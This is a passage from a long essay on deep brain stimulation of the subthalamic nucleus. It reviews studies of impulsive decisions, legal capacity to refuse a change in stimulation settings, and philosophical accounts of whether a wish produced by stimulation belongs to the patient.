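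London, Pourfar and Mogilner (2019), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses to Bursts*, found more hasty answers with stimulation on, but a lower decision threshold did not explain them well. Eight patients heard irregular clicks in both ears and chose the side with more. The sound stopped at an unpredictable time, and patients could answer before or after it stopped. Stimulation raised the share of answers given before the sound stopped from 34.6% to 43.5%. Accuracy on these early answers fell from 80.4% to 69.7% when the correct side was the left. The fitted threshold was clearly lower in only two of the eight patients, and clearly higher in another two.

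London and colleagues used a version of the model in which evidence can leak away. Leaving out the noise, the accumulated evidence a changes at the rate

da/dt = c + λa

where c is the steady rate of new evidence and a negative λ produces the leak. The total then levels off at −c/λ. Take illustrative values of c = 1, λ = −0.5 and a bound of 2.5. The evidence levels off at 2, just short of the bound, so a brief run of clicks on one side fades unless more follow. If λ weakens to −0.25, the evidence would level off at 4, and the person commits on the way there. Stimulation significantly reduced the gap between the bound and the level at which evidence settles. A separate analysis that did not use the model also found that patients reacted more hastily to some bursts of clicks.

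With stimulation on, patients were less likely to wait for the sound to end after an early wrong answer (28% of trials) than after an early correct one (38%). With it off, the outcome of the early answer made no clear difference. But the study was small, and the researchers left no washout period between the two 15-minute blocks. If their account is right, a patient's problem may be less a general lack of caution than a tendency to give too much weight to whatever just happened. An experimenter who measured only speed and errors could not easily tell the two apart.

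### Less checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder

A lower threshold can help someone who gathers too much evidence. Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, tested 12 patients with OCD whose electrodes were in the front and inner part of the STN, away from its motor part. Neither the patients nor the testers knew whether stimulation was on. The researchers waited four hours after turning stimulation on or off before testing, much longer than in most of the other experiments.

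One task used two jars of red and blue beads, one 80% red and the other 80% blue. A computer showed beads from one jar, and participants could see up to 20 before deciding which jar they came from. One patient did not complete the task with stimulation off. The others drew an average of 10.7 beads with stimulation on and 12.6 with it off, while 24 healthy people drew 5.5.

Most of the later beads add very little certainty. Each bead in the leading colour multiplies the odds on that jar by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a lead of three beads gives odds of 64 to 1. After 12 beads the average lead is about seven, which gives odds of more than 10,000 to 1. The patients became less cautious under stimulation but remained far more cautious than healthy people. Voon and colleagues suggest that this change may make patients less likely to check things such as whether the stove is on.

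Stimulation also made the patients more inclined to choose a small sum of money now over a larger sum later. The researchers had expected the opposite. This change may matter more for a refusal than the beads result does, because the pleasure of a bad setting comes at once and many of its harms come later. Studies of Parkinson's patients with stimulation in the motor part of the nucleus have mostly found no such change, so the effect may depend on the position of the electrode. In the Brisbane patient, the modelled current covered most of the limbic part.

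Patients in the OCD study felt equally confident in their answers with stimulation on and off. The calculated probability of being right did not clearly differ either, so their confidence was not obviously misplaced. But they could draw fewer beads without feeling less sure, so asking someone how certain they are might not reveal a change in how they decide.

### Faster movement and more mistakes from the same fibres

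In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, Meyer, Albares and colleagues (2026) found signs that it may be difficult to find a stimulation setting that balances better movement against better self-control. Nineteen patients with Parkinson's disease did a Go/NoGo task, in which they pressed a button when they saw a diamond and held back when they saw a cross. With stimulation on, they reacted faster but wrongly pressed the button on 9.3% of crosses, up from 7.1% with it off. The effect varied between patients, with thirteen making more mistakes and five making fewer.

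The researchers then estimated how far the current spread in 15 of the patients and which nerve fibres it reached. Stimulation of fibres between the STN and the supplementary motor complex, an area at the top of the frontal lobe that helps to start and restrain movements, correlated with both faster reactions (0.76) and extra mistakes (0.73). High correlations are expected here because the method first selects the fibres that best match the patients' results.

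Meyer and colleagues left out one patient at a time and predicted that patient's result from the others. The correlation remained for mistakes, at 0.62, but not for reaction time. The fibre map came from scans of 85 other people with Parkinson's disease, so it could not show the patients' own anatomy. Improvement on the standard movement examination was not clearly related to the fibres. The study therefore suggests that quick starting and poor restraint share a circuit, but it does not show that every movement benefit comes with poor restraint.

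Lowering the stimulation frequency can reduce mistakes, though patients may lose the treatment's main benefit. Kricheldorff, Sauer and Witt (2025), in *20 Hz beta stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves response inhibition*, compared three conditions in 17 patients with Parkinson's disease: no stimulation, each patient's usual setting of at least 130 pulses a second, and 20 pulses a second. Neither the patients nor the testers knew which condition was active. At 20 pulses a second, patients wrongly responded to NoGo signals (signals to hold back) about 10 percentage points less often than in either other condition. They also slowed down more when a NoGo signal was likely.

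The usual setting lowered scores on the movement examination by 11.7 points compared with no stimulation. At 20 pulses a second, the reduction was only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. A patient who chose the slower pulses for better self-control might give up most of the relief they had the surgery to get. Kricheldorff and colleagues suggest combining slow and fast stimulation at different contacts, but they did not test this.

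The 2026 Go/NoGo study found more mistakes with usual stimulation than with none, whereas the 2025 Go/NoGo study found almost the same mistake rate in both conditions. The tasks differed, and the researchers allowed only 35 minutes in the 2026 study and 20 in the 2025 study for stimulation to wear off, so some of its effects may have continued into the "off" tests. In a simpler task, where patients only had to press left or right, they answered faster at the usual setting than at 20 pulses a second, but their error rate was six percentage points higher.

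The burst experiments suggest that the effects of stimulation on movement and decisions might be separable. Stimulation affected movement speed several hundred milliseconds later than it affected the decision, and the size of one effect did not predict the size of the other. A device that could time its pulses precisely might therefore change one without changing the other, even if both depend on the same fibres. Herz and colleagues expect more precise stimulation to reduce side effects, but they doubt that it can ever change movement alone, because people make and revise decisions while they move.

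Until such devices exist, a patient who says that less current will slow their movement may be right. Elated mood may be easier to treat without slowing movement, since moving the current to a higher contact often helps.

### From an answer in seconds to a refusal lasting weeks

These tasks all differ from the decision of a patient who refuses a reduction in March and still refuses it in April. In the laboratory, a button press ends the trial and the person can't take it back, whereas a patient at home can change their mind, talk to their family or telephone the clinic.

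The diffusion model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a patient with a low threshold answers wrongly 27% of the time and decides afresh at each appointment. The chance of the same wrong answer at three appointments in a row is 0.27³, or about 2%. Real appointments are not independent, because people remember what they said and like to be consistent. A patient may stick to a hasty refusal, and one who storms out may miss the next chance to reconsider. Still, haste alone is a poor explanation for a refusal that a patient repeats in several calm conversations.

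Evidence from everyday behaviour suggests that a person can act too quickly without becoming more attracted to risk. Herz and colleagues, in their review, give the example of a patient who jumps up from a chair despite poor balance. Up to about a quarter of medicated Parkinson's patients develop impulse control disorders such as pathological gambling or compulsive shopping. Herz and colleagues report that these disorders mostly improve after surgery, although some patients develop new ones. If quick commitment were enough to cause the disorders, surgery should make them more common. They probably improve because patients then need less dopamine medication, and the medication makes rewards seem larger relative to drawbacks. Lower doses could hide some harm from the stimulation, so the improvement does not prove that the stimulation is harmless.

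In *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025) looked at choices after months of stimulation. They offered patients between 1 and 15 apples on a screen, each worth about one US cent, for squeezing a handle at 10% to 80% of their maximum force. Ten patients accepted 82.2% of the offers both before surgery and four months after it. Another 33 patients, tested an average of 40 months after surgery, accepted 76.6%, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate after surgery.

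Stimulation was associated with faster decisions after the researchers controlled for movement symptoms, medication and other measures. Patients still accepted about as many offers as they did without it. Those with impulse control disorders, by contrast, were more willing to make a great effort for a reward. Ten patients are too few to rule out a modest change, and choices about a few cents' worth of apples are poor evidence of how someone would decide about their savings or marriage. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who decide faster will also decide differently.

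### Haste and elation as separate causes of a bad veto

A patient may refuse a reduction in stimulation because they decide too quickly, or because everything about the present setting looks good to them. The diffusion model represents haste as a lowered bound. It can represent elation as a change in the drift, so that evidence for a reduction seems to count against it. No experiment has fitted the model to elated patients' decisions about their own stimulators, so this only illustrates the difference.

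Suppose that the setting is harmful but the patient's mood has turned the drift from 1 to −1. The patient reaches the wrong answer 88% of the time with a bound of 1, and 73% of the time with a bound of 0.5. Longer thought makes the mistake more likely here because the patient collects more misleading evidence. Asking an elated patient to wait overnight may therefore produce a firmer refusal, though the same advice could help a patient who answered in a hurry.

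The two causes also reduce what the clinician learns by different amounts. Suppose again that 70% of settings are good, and that haste affects answers about good and harmful settings equally. If the error rate is 12%, an answer of "keep it" raises the probability that the setting is good to about 94%. If the error rate is 27%, the probability is still about 86%, much higher than the 71% in the earlier example of altered judgment, because hasty answers are noisy but still depend on whether the setting is harmful.

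Haste and a change in mood may occur together. Pote and colleagues leave open whether the impulsiveness they measured contributes to psychiatric side effects such as hypomania. A patient could also become hasty with no change in mood. In the OCD study, anxiety scores were the same with stimulation on and off even though the patients drew fewer beads, but an anxiety score would not necessarily reflect elation.

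A poor score on a dots or Go/NoGo task is therefore weak grounds for doubting a refusal that a patient has considered for a month, and it is even weaker evidence of whether the patient can weigh information in the legal sense. A good score would not be much reassurance about an elated patient either, because these tasks have a correct answer that the experimenter knows and the patient has no reason to dislike. An elated patient may judge moving dots well and still be unable to see anything wrong with four hours of sleep.

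## Decision-making capacity that depends on the device setting

A clinician who doubts a patient's capacity to refuse cannot test it with a reaction-time task, because legal capacity does not depend on how fast or skilfully someone decides. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people aged 16 and over can decide about their own medical treatment, so patients do not have to prove their capacity. Meier and D'Sa describe the two-stage assessment used when someone challenges a patient's capacity.

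The assessor first asks whether the patient can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. The assessor asks whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause only if the patient cannot do at least one of these things. The impairment does not need a diagnosis, so a change in mood caused by a stimulator could qualify. But a patient who can do all four things has capacity, regardless of how much current reaches the limbic part of the STN.

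The test applies to one decision at a time. A patient may be able to choose between two painkillers but not between two stimulation settings with different long-term risks. The four abilities come in degrees, but for any given decision a patient either has capacity or lacks it. Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. If a patient lacks capacity, other people decide in the patient's best interests.

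### Four abilities and how assessors measure them

Assessors in the United States usually rely on a model of four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Mandarelli and colleagues apply this model to DBS. Understanding includes retaining the information, and reasoning includes comparing the alternatives and working out how each would affect everyday life. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself, so a patient who can recite the symptoms of mania but denies being manic may understand the condition without appreciating it. The English Act does not list appreciation separately, but an English assessor can raise the same problem by asking whether the patient is weighing the information.

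An assessor usually explains the options, asks the patient to repeat them in their own words, and asks for reasons. The best-supported structured interviews are the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) and a version for clinical research. They rate the abilities separately and have no pass mark, so the assessor still has to judge whether the patient performed well enough for the decision at hand.

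Capacity interviews such as the MacCAT-T mostly measure how people handle information, and low mood affects this less than one might expect. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports that one study of depressed inpatients found impaired understanding in 5.4% and impaired reasoning in 7.6%. Two studies of consent to electroconvulsive therapy found no correlation between the severity of depression and MacCAT-T scores. Either severe depression usually leaves capacity intact, or it changes decisions in ways that the interview does not detect.

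Much less evidence exists about people with implants. Mandarelli and colleagues found no studies of decision-making capacity in DBS patients with dystonia, essential tremor or Tourette syndrome. They do note that STN stimulation is associated with a gradual decline in verbal fluency, working memory and executive functions such as planning. A patient could therefore lose capacity without becoming elated, if they could no longer hold two options in mind long enough to compare them.

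### Threshold and supra-threshold effects

Meier and D'Sa say that stimulation has a threshold effect when it moves a patient between having and lacking decision-making capacity. Their fictional example is Margaret, a 52-year-old with epilepsy that drugs do not control. She can decide with her stimulator on, but when it is off, she has seizures that make it difficult to retain and weigh information, especially for a complex decision. An opioid painkiller can also confuse one patient so badly that they lose capacity, or relieve another's severe pain enough to restore it.

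Meier and D'Sa illustrate a supra-threshold effect, where the choice changes but capacity remains, with the imagined case of Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that might remove it. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she finds the risks and long recovery of the harder operation unacceptable, but with it off, she feels more confident about having that operation. She has capacity both times because she understands, retains and weighs the information.

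A capacity test would detect the change in Margaret but not the one in Ruth. It also wouldn't help choose between Ruth's two answers, because each is legally valid when she gives it. Meier and D'Sa suggest asking patients like her in both states, which raises the problem of what to do when the answers differ.

Ruth's pessimism is the opposite of the elation in the published cases, but it affects her decision in the same kind of way. Stimulation often alters mood, which influences how much risk people will tolerate. It can also change how many considerations a patient takes into account and how fluently they talk to the clinician, who may then give them different information. An assessor would therefore be wrong to look only for unusual cheerfulness.

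### A patient with capacity only when he could not move

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues reported a threshold effect in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Their patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease and electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus (STN). Three years after the implantation, he was hospitalised with mania caused by the stimulation. His behaviour was chaotic, he had grandiose ideas and serious debts, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent. A mood stabiliser did not help.

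Adjusting the stimulation returned his mood to normal and restored his insight and judgment. But his movement symptoms became so much worse that he could not leave his bed, and his doctors found no intermediate setting that preserved both his judgment and his ability to move.

He had not always faced such a stark choice. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert later explained in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017) that the margin between the voltage he needed to move and the voltage that made him manic shrank as his disease progressed. For example, if a patient needs 2 volts to walk and becomes manic at 3, clinicians can choose a setting in between. If the disease progresses until walking takes 3.2 volts, no setting lets the patient walk without mania. Meier and D'Sa's summary of the case suggests that he lost capacity when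 the stimulator was activated, but according to the original account, he was admitted three years later. A patient who has capacity at a given setting this year may therefore lack it at the setting they need in a few years.

His two remaining options were to live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move acceptably and manage everyday activities. His doctors considered him competent without stimulation, so they asked him to choose while it was off. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

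Whether this man had capacity depended on the device setting. His doctors could give him capacity or take it away, so they also controlled whether his refusal would be legally valid. A less careful team could have left the current high and disregarded his objections, or lowered it only when they expected him to agree with them. English law gives some protection against the first abuse, because the Act requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. Meier and D'Sa think these steps should include changing the stimulator's state, even if the chance of success is slim.

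He had capacity with the stimulator off, but his condition in that state could still bias his choice. He was bedridden when he decided, and that immediate misery may have made the mania seem less bad than it was. But he had also lived with the mania and run up debts during it, so he knew more about both options than most patients know about an operation they agree to. *Manipulation of mental competence* does not claim that he felt more himself with the stimulator on, a possibility that philosophers have since debated.

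### Does a competent choice settle later refusals?

The philosopher Walter Glannon found the decision paradoxical because, as Richter quotes him, an autonomous decision to consent would deprive the man of his "capacity to subsequently choose to continue this treatment". Everyone who agrees to a general anaesthetic also gives up capacity for a few hours, and nobody thinks the surgeon needs fresh consent halfway through. But an anaesthetised patient has no opinion about the operation, while a manic patient is awake, may stay manic for years, and can object every day.

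How much weight the patient's earlier choice should carry depends on what he later objects to. If he demands to leave the ward, he is objecting to a foreseeable consequence of the option he chose while he had capacity. If he lacks capacity when he objects, the earlier choice is a strong reason to keep him there. It is unlikely to be sufficient, since detention usually needs a legal basis besides the patient's past consent, and his doctors did use a legal commitment.

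Suppose instead that he refuses a small reduction in current that would leave him able to walk. He accepted mania only because no setting gave him both movement and judgment. If a new drug or a better electrode position made such a setting possible, his earlier choice would support the change he now refuses.

A plea to stop the stimulation would be the hardest to answer. The patient might say on the ward that he can no longer bear the mania and would rather be bedridden. Manic patients rarely complain of being manic, so the complaint would be a sign that something had changed, even though his doctors could call it an incompetent change of mind. They could lower the current and ask him again once his judgment had returned. This would briefly return him to the state he had chosen to avoid, which is a much smaller harm than leaving him for years in a condition he no longer accepts.

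The earlier choice also does not cover unrelated matters. Agreeing to stimulation and a psychiatric ward is not agreeing to cancer surgery two years later. If he regains capacity while stimulated, the earlier choice does not bind him. Under English law, as Meier and D'Sa describe it, an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who has capacity now, even if they also had capacity when they made it.

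Richter similarly thinks that advance instructions could help when a patient is in an untreatable manic state and cannot decide. But if the device has changed only the patient's personality, he considers removing the device far too intrusive, even if the patient asked for this before treatment. A patient who has become unpleasant but still has capacity can refuse like anyone else.

### How an elated patient passes the test

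Many elated patients keep some of their judgment, unlike the Dutch patient, who had lost his altogether. The invented answers below show how a patient like the one described earlier, who moves freely, sleeps four hours a night and has started to gamble, could pass or fail on each ability.

| Ability | An answer that would probably pass | An answer that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and retaining | Explains that the current may be causing the gambling and that a reduction might stop it | Cannot repeat this after several explanations |
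| Appreciation | Admits to having lost money since the last adjustment | Says that the losses were part of a winning system |
| Weighing or reasoning | Would rather lose some money than go back to shuffling | Says that nothing could possibly go wrong |
| Communicating | Gives the same clear answer throughout | Changes the answer from minute to minute |

All the passing answers are compatible with a mood that makes the losses feel trivial. A simple formula shows where the mood comes in. Let b be the benefit of the present setting, p the probability of a serious harm, L the size of that harm, and w the weight the patient gives to it. The patient keeps the setting if

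b > w · p · L

With the illustrative values b = 10, p = 0.3 and L = 50, a patient with w = 1 accepts a reduction because wpL is 15, which is greater than b. If elation lowers w to 0.5, wpL falls to 7.5, which is less than b, and the patient refuses. The facts are the same in both cases, and the patient can state them equally well.

An assessor can check the patient's estimate of the probability of harm (p) against the medical evidence and ask whether the patient understands how large the loss (L) would be. But there is no correct weight (w) to give that risk. Mountaineers and people who put their savings into a restaurant give little weight to serious risks, and this isn't usually treated as a reason to doubt their capacity. If a low w were enough to fail the test, many people without implants would fail it too.

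At the extreme, giving a risk too little weight becomes an inability to weigh it. If w is zero, no harm, however large, could change the decision. An assessor could therefore ask what would change the patient's mind. A patient who says they would accept a reduction if they had to borrow money, or if their daughter stopped visiting, is still weighing the harm, but one who cannot name anything may not be. The answer can mislead, because an elated patient may name a limit they never expect to reach, then ignore it when they do.

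The man in Brisbane, who defended his setting while slightly elated, would probably have passed a capacity test, since he could give a reason and name a drawback. Months later, when he was manic and deluded, he would almost certainly have failed. Capacity tests distinguish these two conditions fairly well.

### Stricter tests for riskier choices

One response is a risk-sensitive standard, often called a sliding scale, which demands more of a patient when more is at stake. A patient would need only a rough grasp of the consequences to refuse a blood test, but much clearer understanding and reasoning to refuse to leave a dangerous device setting.

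The case for it rests on the cost of mistakes. An assessor is rarely certain. Let q be the probability that the patient has capacity, A the wrong done by overruling a patient who has it, and H the harm of following the choice of a patient who lacks it. Overruling the patient has an expected cost of q · A, and following the choice has an expected cost of (1 − q) · H. Following the choice is better when

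q > H / (H + A)

If wrongly following a patient's choice and wrongly overriding it are equally bad, the choice should stand whenever the patient is more than 50% likely to have capacity. If wrongly following it would be nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. A patient who is 70% likely to have capacity could then decide about a minor matter but not a dangerous one.

Under English law, by contrast, assessors presume that a patient has capacity and decide the question on the balance of probabilities. A person who is 70% likely to have capacity is therefore treated as having it, whatever the stakes. A worried clinician can still spend longer on the assessment or ask a colleague to repeat it, which makes the judgment more reliable without raising the standard the patient has to meet.

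The main objection to a sliding scale is that it lets clinicians overrule choices they dislike. Suppose a clinician offers a reduction, regards accepting it as safe and refusing it as dangerous, and so sets the threshold for capacity at 50% for accepting and 90% for refusing. A patient at 70% then has the capacity to accept but not to refuse, even though both answers concern the same two settings and require the same understanding. The patient has no veto, because only agreement would count as a valid decision.

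Defenders can reply that the two answers have different consequences, and that a mistaken yes is easier to correct. This is plausible when a small reduction in current would do the patient little harm, but much less so when reducing the current would leave the patient unable to walk. The size of H also depends on whose values the clinician uses to estimate it. Many people would consider losing their judgment worse than losing movement, but the Dutch patient, when he had capacity, chose to lose his judgment rather than his movement.

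*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* raises a related worry that holding depressed patients to a stricter standard of competence than other people would make access to treatment unfair and add to the stigma they already face. Doctors who judge competence by the content of a decision are also likely to disrespect unconventional choices. The argument is against standards based on diagnosis rather than on the stakes of the decision, but the two would be hard to separate in DBS, since nearly all the patients facing the strictest tests would have a neurological or psychiatric illness. The article still recommends a thorough individual assessment before surgery, because DBS for depression is invasive and experimental.

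Agreement can be as suspect as refusal, so a clinician who looks closely only at refusals can miss patients who are not competent to consent. The same article describes a 49-year-old woman whose doctors offered her electroconvulsive therapy for depression. When they told her that about one patient in 3,000 died from complications, she replied that she hoped to be the one. She understood the risk and accepted the recommended treatment, yet the article concludes that she was not competent to consent, because she wanted the harm that consent is meant to prevent.

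The fairest version of a stricter test would therefore fix the level of scrutiny before the patient answers, and apply it whether the patient agrees or refuses. This removes the incentive to question only the patients who disagree. The drawback is that some patients who would have accepted a reduction will turn out to lack capacity, and someone else will have to decide for them.

### Why an implant does not rebut the presumption

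Meier and D'Sa reject the assumption that anyone with an active stimulator lacks capacity until an assessor finds otherwise. They argue that it would put the autonomy of the whole group at risk, and that English practice does not treat people on psychoactive drugs this way.

The risk of hypomania does not justify presuming that patients with stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus lack capacity. If 4% of them become hypomanic, that is 40 out of 1,000. Even if all 40 lost capacity, the presumption would be unfounded for the other 960. Some of the 960 may lack capacity for other reasons, such as dementia, but the implant is not evidence of that. Stimulation can also help patients take part in decisions, for instance by improving their verbal memory or making it physically easier for them to communicate.

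Even a diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether a person can consent. Mandarelli and colleagues mention a pilot trial of DBS for dementia in Parkinson's disease whose investigators considered all six participants able to consent. Mandarelli and colleagues want larger studies to assess this ability more carefully, but they do not suggest that the diagnosis alone should have excluded anyone.

Evidence about the particular patient, such as new debts or sleeplessness that began soon after a change of setting, can justify an assessment. A refusal to have the stimulator switched off for a second interview is not such evidence. Meier and D'Sa hold that patients with capacity who refuse this keep the right to decide about their treatment. Otherwise, a clinician could offer to reduce the stimulation, treat the refusal as a symptom, and use it to take away the patient's right to refuse.

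## Whether a wish produced by stimulation is the patient's own

A patient with capacity may still refuse a reduction in stimulation because of a mood that the stimulation produced. Anyone who doubts that this refusal is the patient's own has to explain what makes a wish a person's own.

### Endorsement, lasting values and life story

One answer is that a wish is the patient's own if the patient endorses it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separates first-order desires to do something from second-order desires about which desires to have. On this view, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have, so an addict who takes a drug while wishing to be free of the craving is not acting autonomously.

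The article applies the model to a 45-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypomanic under stimulation, broke into a parked car on a crowded street and later could not explain why. He had probably followed an impulse he did not endorse. The model is harder to apply to another patient, who began writing religious poems although he had never shown interest in religion. The poems may have been a manic whim or the release of a suppressed wish, and according to the article, a case report cannot settle which.

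The philosopher David DeGrazia adds a condition about where the endorsement comes from. As Pugh and colleagues summarise his view, people change themselves autonomously if they prefer the change, they identify with that preference, and this identification is not mainly the result of influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. The poet's new interest fails the last condition if he would be horrified to learn that an electrode had made him religious, but meets it if he would not mind.

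Pugh and colleagues instead ask whether the wish fits the patient's lasting values. On their account, to value something is to believe that it is good and that one has reason to pursue it, and the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. People can change radically and stay authentic, but each change has to make sense in light of other values they keep. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him by showing that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought was bad. A change in stimulation settings that lifts someone's mood within a minute gives them no such reason to revise their values.

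Pugh and colleagues treat altered urges differently from altered values. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual under stimulation. Once the urges were satisfied, he returned to his normal self and was dismayed that he could not control them. Because he still disapproved of the urges, he could judge whether better movement was worth this side effect. A patient whom stimulation has made apathetic may want to continue because nothing seems to matter, including the apathy. Pugh and colleagues would give this preference much less weight. An elated patient's refusal can be doubted for the same reason if the elation has changed how bad a loss seems.

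On a third kind of account, a wish is a person's own if it fits the story they tell about their life. But that story may include much that the person would rather lose. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, whom Pugh and colleagues discuss, point out that for someone with a long history of OCD, more obsessions might fit the story best. Meier and D'Sa add that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, and weave both into a story that seems coherent. Few clinicians know a patient's life well enough to notice which parts of the story come from stimulation.

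| Account | What would make the poems the man's own | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | He stands by his wish to write them | Stimulation may have changed his opinion of them |
| Lasting values | Something he already cared about makes the new interest intelligible | He may never have mentioned it to anyone |
| Life story | The poems fit the story he tells about himself | He may have adapted the story to fit the poems |

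A wish's poor fit with the patient's other attitudes is only weak evidence that it isn't the patient's own, since people without implants are inconsistent too. Richter gives the example of someone who accepts the arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway, and regards this inconsistency as part of an authentic self.

A wish can also come to fit a patient's character over time. Pugh and colleagues accept that a person who has had anorexia for many years may hold its values authentically, having built a coherent character around them. By the same reasoning, a patient who stays on one stimulation setting for ten years may arrange their friendships, work and opinions around the mood it produces. A refusal that began as an effect of stimulation could then become the patient's own because nobody questioned it, so clinicians who have doubts should raise them early.

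### Approval before or after the change

The Dutch ethicist Maartje Schermer applies an endorsement test to the young woman with OCD whose psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, switched off a setting that made her happy but left her compulsions unchanged. Schermer sees no obvious sign that she lacked the cognitive abilities to decide, but asks whether her elation had given her preferences that were not really hers.

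Following DeGrazia and the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, Schermer holds that a change in someone's character or outlook is authentic if they know how it came about, approve of it, and were not forced into it or manipulated without their knowledge. She requires their approval only after the change, though she would find it reassuring if they had also approved beforehand, or approved with the stimulation both on and off. On Schermer's account, the woman's wish to keep the setting could be her own.

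The woman evidently knew that stimulation was causing her happiness, because she asked Denys to leave the settings alone. Other patients would fail this condition. The man who bought a sports car in an online auction attributed his urges to boredom and free will, and the man in Brisbane never accepted that stimulation had caused his mania. Even sincere approval from either man would not be enough for Schermer.

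Sometimes the doctors do not know the cause either. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 63-year-old man whose family had called him stingy, but who started gambling within a month of receiving STN stimulation. He ran up debts and had to sell his house. The gambling stopped when his doctors withdrew pergolide, a Parkinson's drug, and left the stimulator running. If they had told him earlier that the stimulation was to blame, he would have judged the change by a false or at best incomplete explanation.

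Knowing that stimulation is affecting their judgment may not help patients much. People who know that wine is making them confident still feel confident, and a patient who knows that the current has made their debts seem trivial may still find them trivial.

An earlier account by Merkel and co-authors requires people to approve of a change before it happens. The two accounts conflict whenever a patient changes their mind.

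| Approves beforehand | Approves afterwards | Meets the earlier requirement | Meets Schermer's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

Requiring prior approval rules out every change that nobody foresaw, including good ones. The young woman could hardly have given prior approval to happiness that her doctors did not expect. A depressed patient who feels worthless might also reject in advance the self-respect that successful treatment would bring. But if only later approval matters, the person who decides is always someone the device has already changed.

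Later disapproval deserves more trust than later approval, at least when the stimulation lifts mood. Such stimulation makes most things look better, so a patient who agreed to a change and now hates it is objecting despite that effect. A patient who feared the change and now loves it may be right, but would also feel this way if the stimulation had merely altered their standards.

Schermer also doubts whether the setting was good for the woman. She adopts the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory that well-being is being happy with one's life, provided one is informed and judges by one's own values. A woman whose compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends would probably not meet this standard, though Schermer allows that she might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable. Because the theory requires the woman's values to be her own, any doubt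 about whether her approval was her own is also a reason to doubt that her life was going well.

### The circularity objection

The woman would have been giving her approval in a mood that the stimulator had produced. This leads to an objection:

1. A wish is the patient's own if the patient endorses it.
2. The patient endorses it under the same stimulation that produced it.
3. Whatever produced the wish may also have produced the endorsement.
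4. The endorsement therefore cannot tell an owned wish from an induced one.

Frankfurt and DeGrazia hold that the desires a person carefully endorses are authentic. The ethicists Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope make the more general objection that this view is little help to people who are struggling to work out which of their desires are authentic. Pugh and colleagues take their point to be that careful reflection is a guide only if it is itself authentic. A stimulator makes this worry more specific, because it is an identifiable cause that may have altered the patient's reflection.

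If endorsing a wish is what makes it one's own, then a wish that an elated patient endorses is the patient's own, and the endorsement cannot be mistaken. Critics can reply that endorsements with certain causes should not count, but they then need a standard other than endorsement to identify those causes. DeGrazia's condition about alienating influences does not provide one, because it relies on what the patient would think on reflection.

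If a wish is the patient's own because of something other than endorsement, such as its fit with lasting values, and endorsement is only evidence of this, then the objection is about how reliable that evidence is. Like the answer "keep it", an endorsement is weak evidence if patients would endorse a wish that is not their own almost as readily as one that is. The objection's premise is that stimulation may produce the endorsement, and its conclusion is that endorsement cannot distinguish the two kinds of wish. The conclusion follows only if patients endorse both kinds about equally often.

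Stimulation can produce a desire or a feeling without making the patient approve of it. The hypersexual man disowned his urges, and the man in Tübingen found 5 volts too much. Elation is harder to guard against because it may affect the patient's opinion of everything, including the elation itself. Case reports like these cannot show how often elated patients endorse a wish that they would otherwise reject.

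The wish and the endorsement do not always arise under the same stimulation. The man in Tübingen was receiving 3 volts when he asked for more, whereas the Dutch patient chose mania while receiving no stimulation. The man with the sports car still defended his urges as his own after a change of setting had ended the behaviour. He was still being stimulated, but the setting that probably caused the spending cannot fully explain an endorsement that outlasted it. He may have meant it, or he may have found it easier to defend what he had done than to disown it.

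The conclusion also wrongly assumes that a wish cannot be both "owned" and "induced". Stimulation lifted the Brisbane patient's mood and gave him the energy to go fishing with friends again, but his wish to do so also came from his character, as he had been gregarious before his illness. The objection is more convincing against wishes unrelated to anything the patient cared about before.

The objection therefore counts against using endorsement as the only test, but it does not rule out other evidence of what a patient values. Pugh and colleagues answer Erler and Hope in this way, by asking whether the endorsement belongs to a character that developed through intelligible changes. An elated patient may misremember that history, but others can check it against letters, bank statements and the recollections of old friends.

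### No neutral mood

Meier and D'Sa argue that the patient has no neutral state in which to check the wish, because the patient is always either under the influence of the stimulation or not. The circularity objection may seem to assume such a state. Meier and D'Sa add that an implant can gradually become part of someone's identity, so a patient's authentic wishes may sometimes be the ones they voice under stimulation.

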